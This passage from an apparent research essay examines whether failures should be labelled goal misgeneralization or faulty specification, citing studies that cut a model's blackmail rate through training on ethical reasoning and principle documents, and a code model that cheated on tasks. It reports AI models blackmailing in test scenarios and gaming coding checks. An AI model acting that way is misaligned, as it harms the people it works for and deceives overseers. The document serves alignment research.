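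Their first remedy was to train the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced similar temptations and did the right thing. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant acted acceptably in both sets, so something else in the responses caused the difference. Comparisons with equal numbers of examples gave similar results. However, the reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the responses may also have differed in length or style.

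More surprisingly, the researchers matched their best results from 85 million tokens (small chunks of text) with only 3 million. The smaller set consisted of conversations less like the test, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. As one step in preparing them, Claude rewrote its replies to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, so the content of the advice mattered a great deal.

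Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model would fall back on. Before the usual chat training, they trained it on documents about the company's principles and stories about AI systems that behaved well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and in further experiments the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These documents are data in the stage where they are used and a source of inductive bias in every later stage, so the feedback-and-data and whole-setup readings overlap for a system trained in several stages. The designers also chose this bias for its expected effect, which satisfies the intermediate rule about specifying effects. But they did so by writing documents describing how an AI should behave, and they admit they don't fully understand why some formats work better than others.

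### Whether the label leads to the right repair

Calling a failure goal misgeneralization steers designers away from rewriting the reward, but it doesn't favour any of the other possible repairs, such as adding unusual levels, asking a person about the goal, changing the prompts, supplying reasons or altering an earlier stage of training.

The same repair can also work for both kinds of failure. Wichers and colleagues used their technique on the restaurant reviews, where correct scores happened to track an irrelevant feature, and on a model trained entirely on code that cheated, where the examples themselves were wrong. The model that was asked to cheat during training cheated less afterward and solved more problems correctly than it did when trained without the request. Most people would call the first case goal misgeneralization and the second a faulty specification, but neither repair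 involved correcting the feedback. Ngo's measure is based on how much the rewards would have to change, so it would leave out this easier repair in both cases.

Kutasov and colleagues found it more useful to diagnose the cause than to apply either label. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, directly on scenarios like the test had brought its blackmail close to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models with broader training. The direct training might have been enough if the cause had been a bad reward in those particular scenarios. Because the cause was instead a gap in what the model had learned more generally, nearly eliminating the blackmail also made the problem harder to detect.

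### A test of whether designers can choose a bias

The successful repairs worked mainly through levels, examples, prompts, documents or a person's answer. In these studies, no designer kept all the data fixed, changed only the network or optimizer, and correctly predicted which goal the system would learn. Such a result is the most important evidence missing for the whole-setup view.

Ordinary CoinRun would be a good place to test whether the choice of network affects which goal an agent learns, because its reward and levels favour neither seeking the coin nor running to the wall. The designers would pick two networks and state in advance which goal each would produce. They would then train perhaps 20 copies of each on exactly the same levels. Both groups would need to perform equally well in ordinary play, because a difference in skill could look like a difference in goals. The designers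 would then move the coin to see which goal each agent pursued.

One correct prediction could be luck, or the result of trying many networks and reporting the pair that worked. So the designers would have to repeat the test in new games, without adjusting the networks after seeing how they generalized. If someone just guessed which network would learn which goal, they would be right in ten games out of ten about once in 1,000 attempts.
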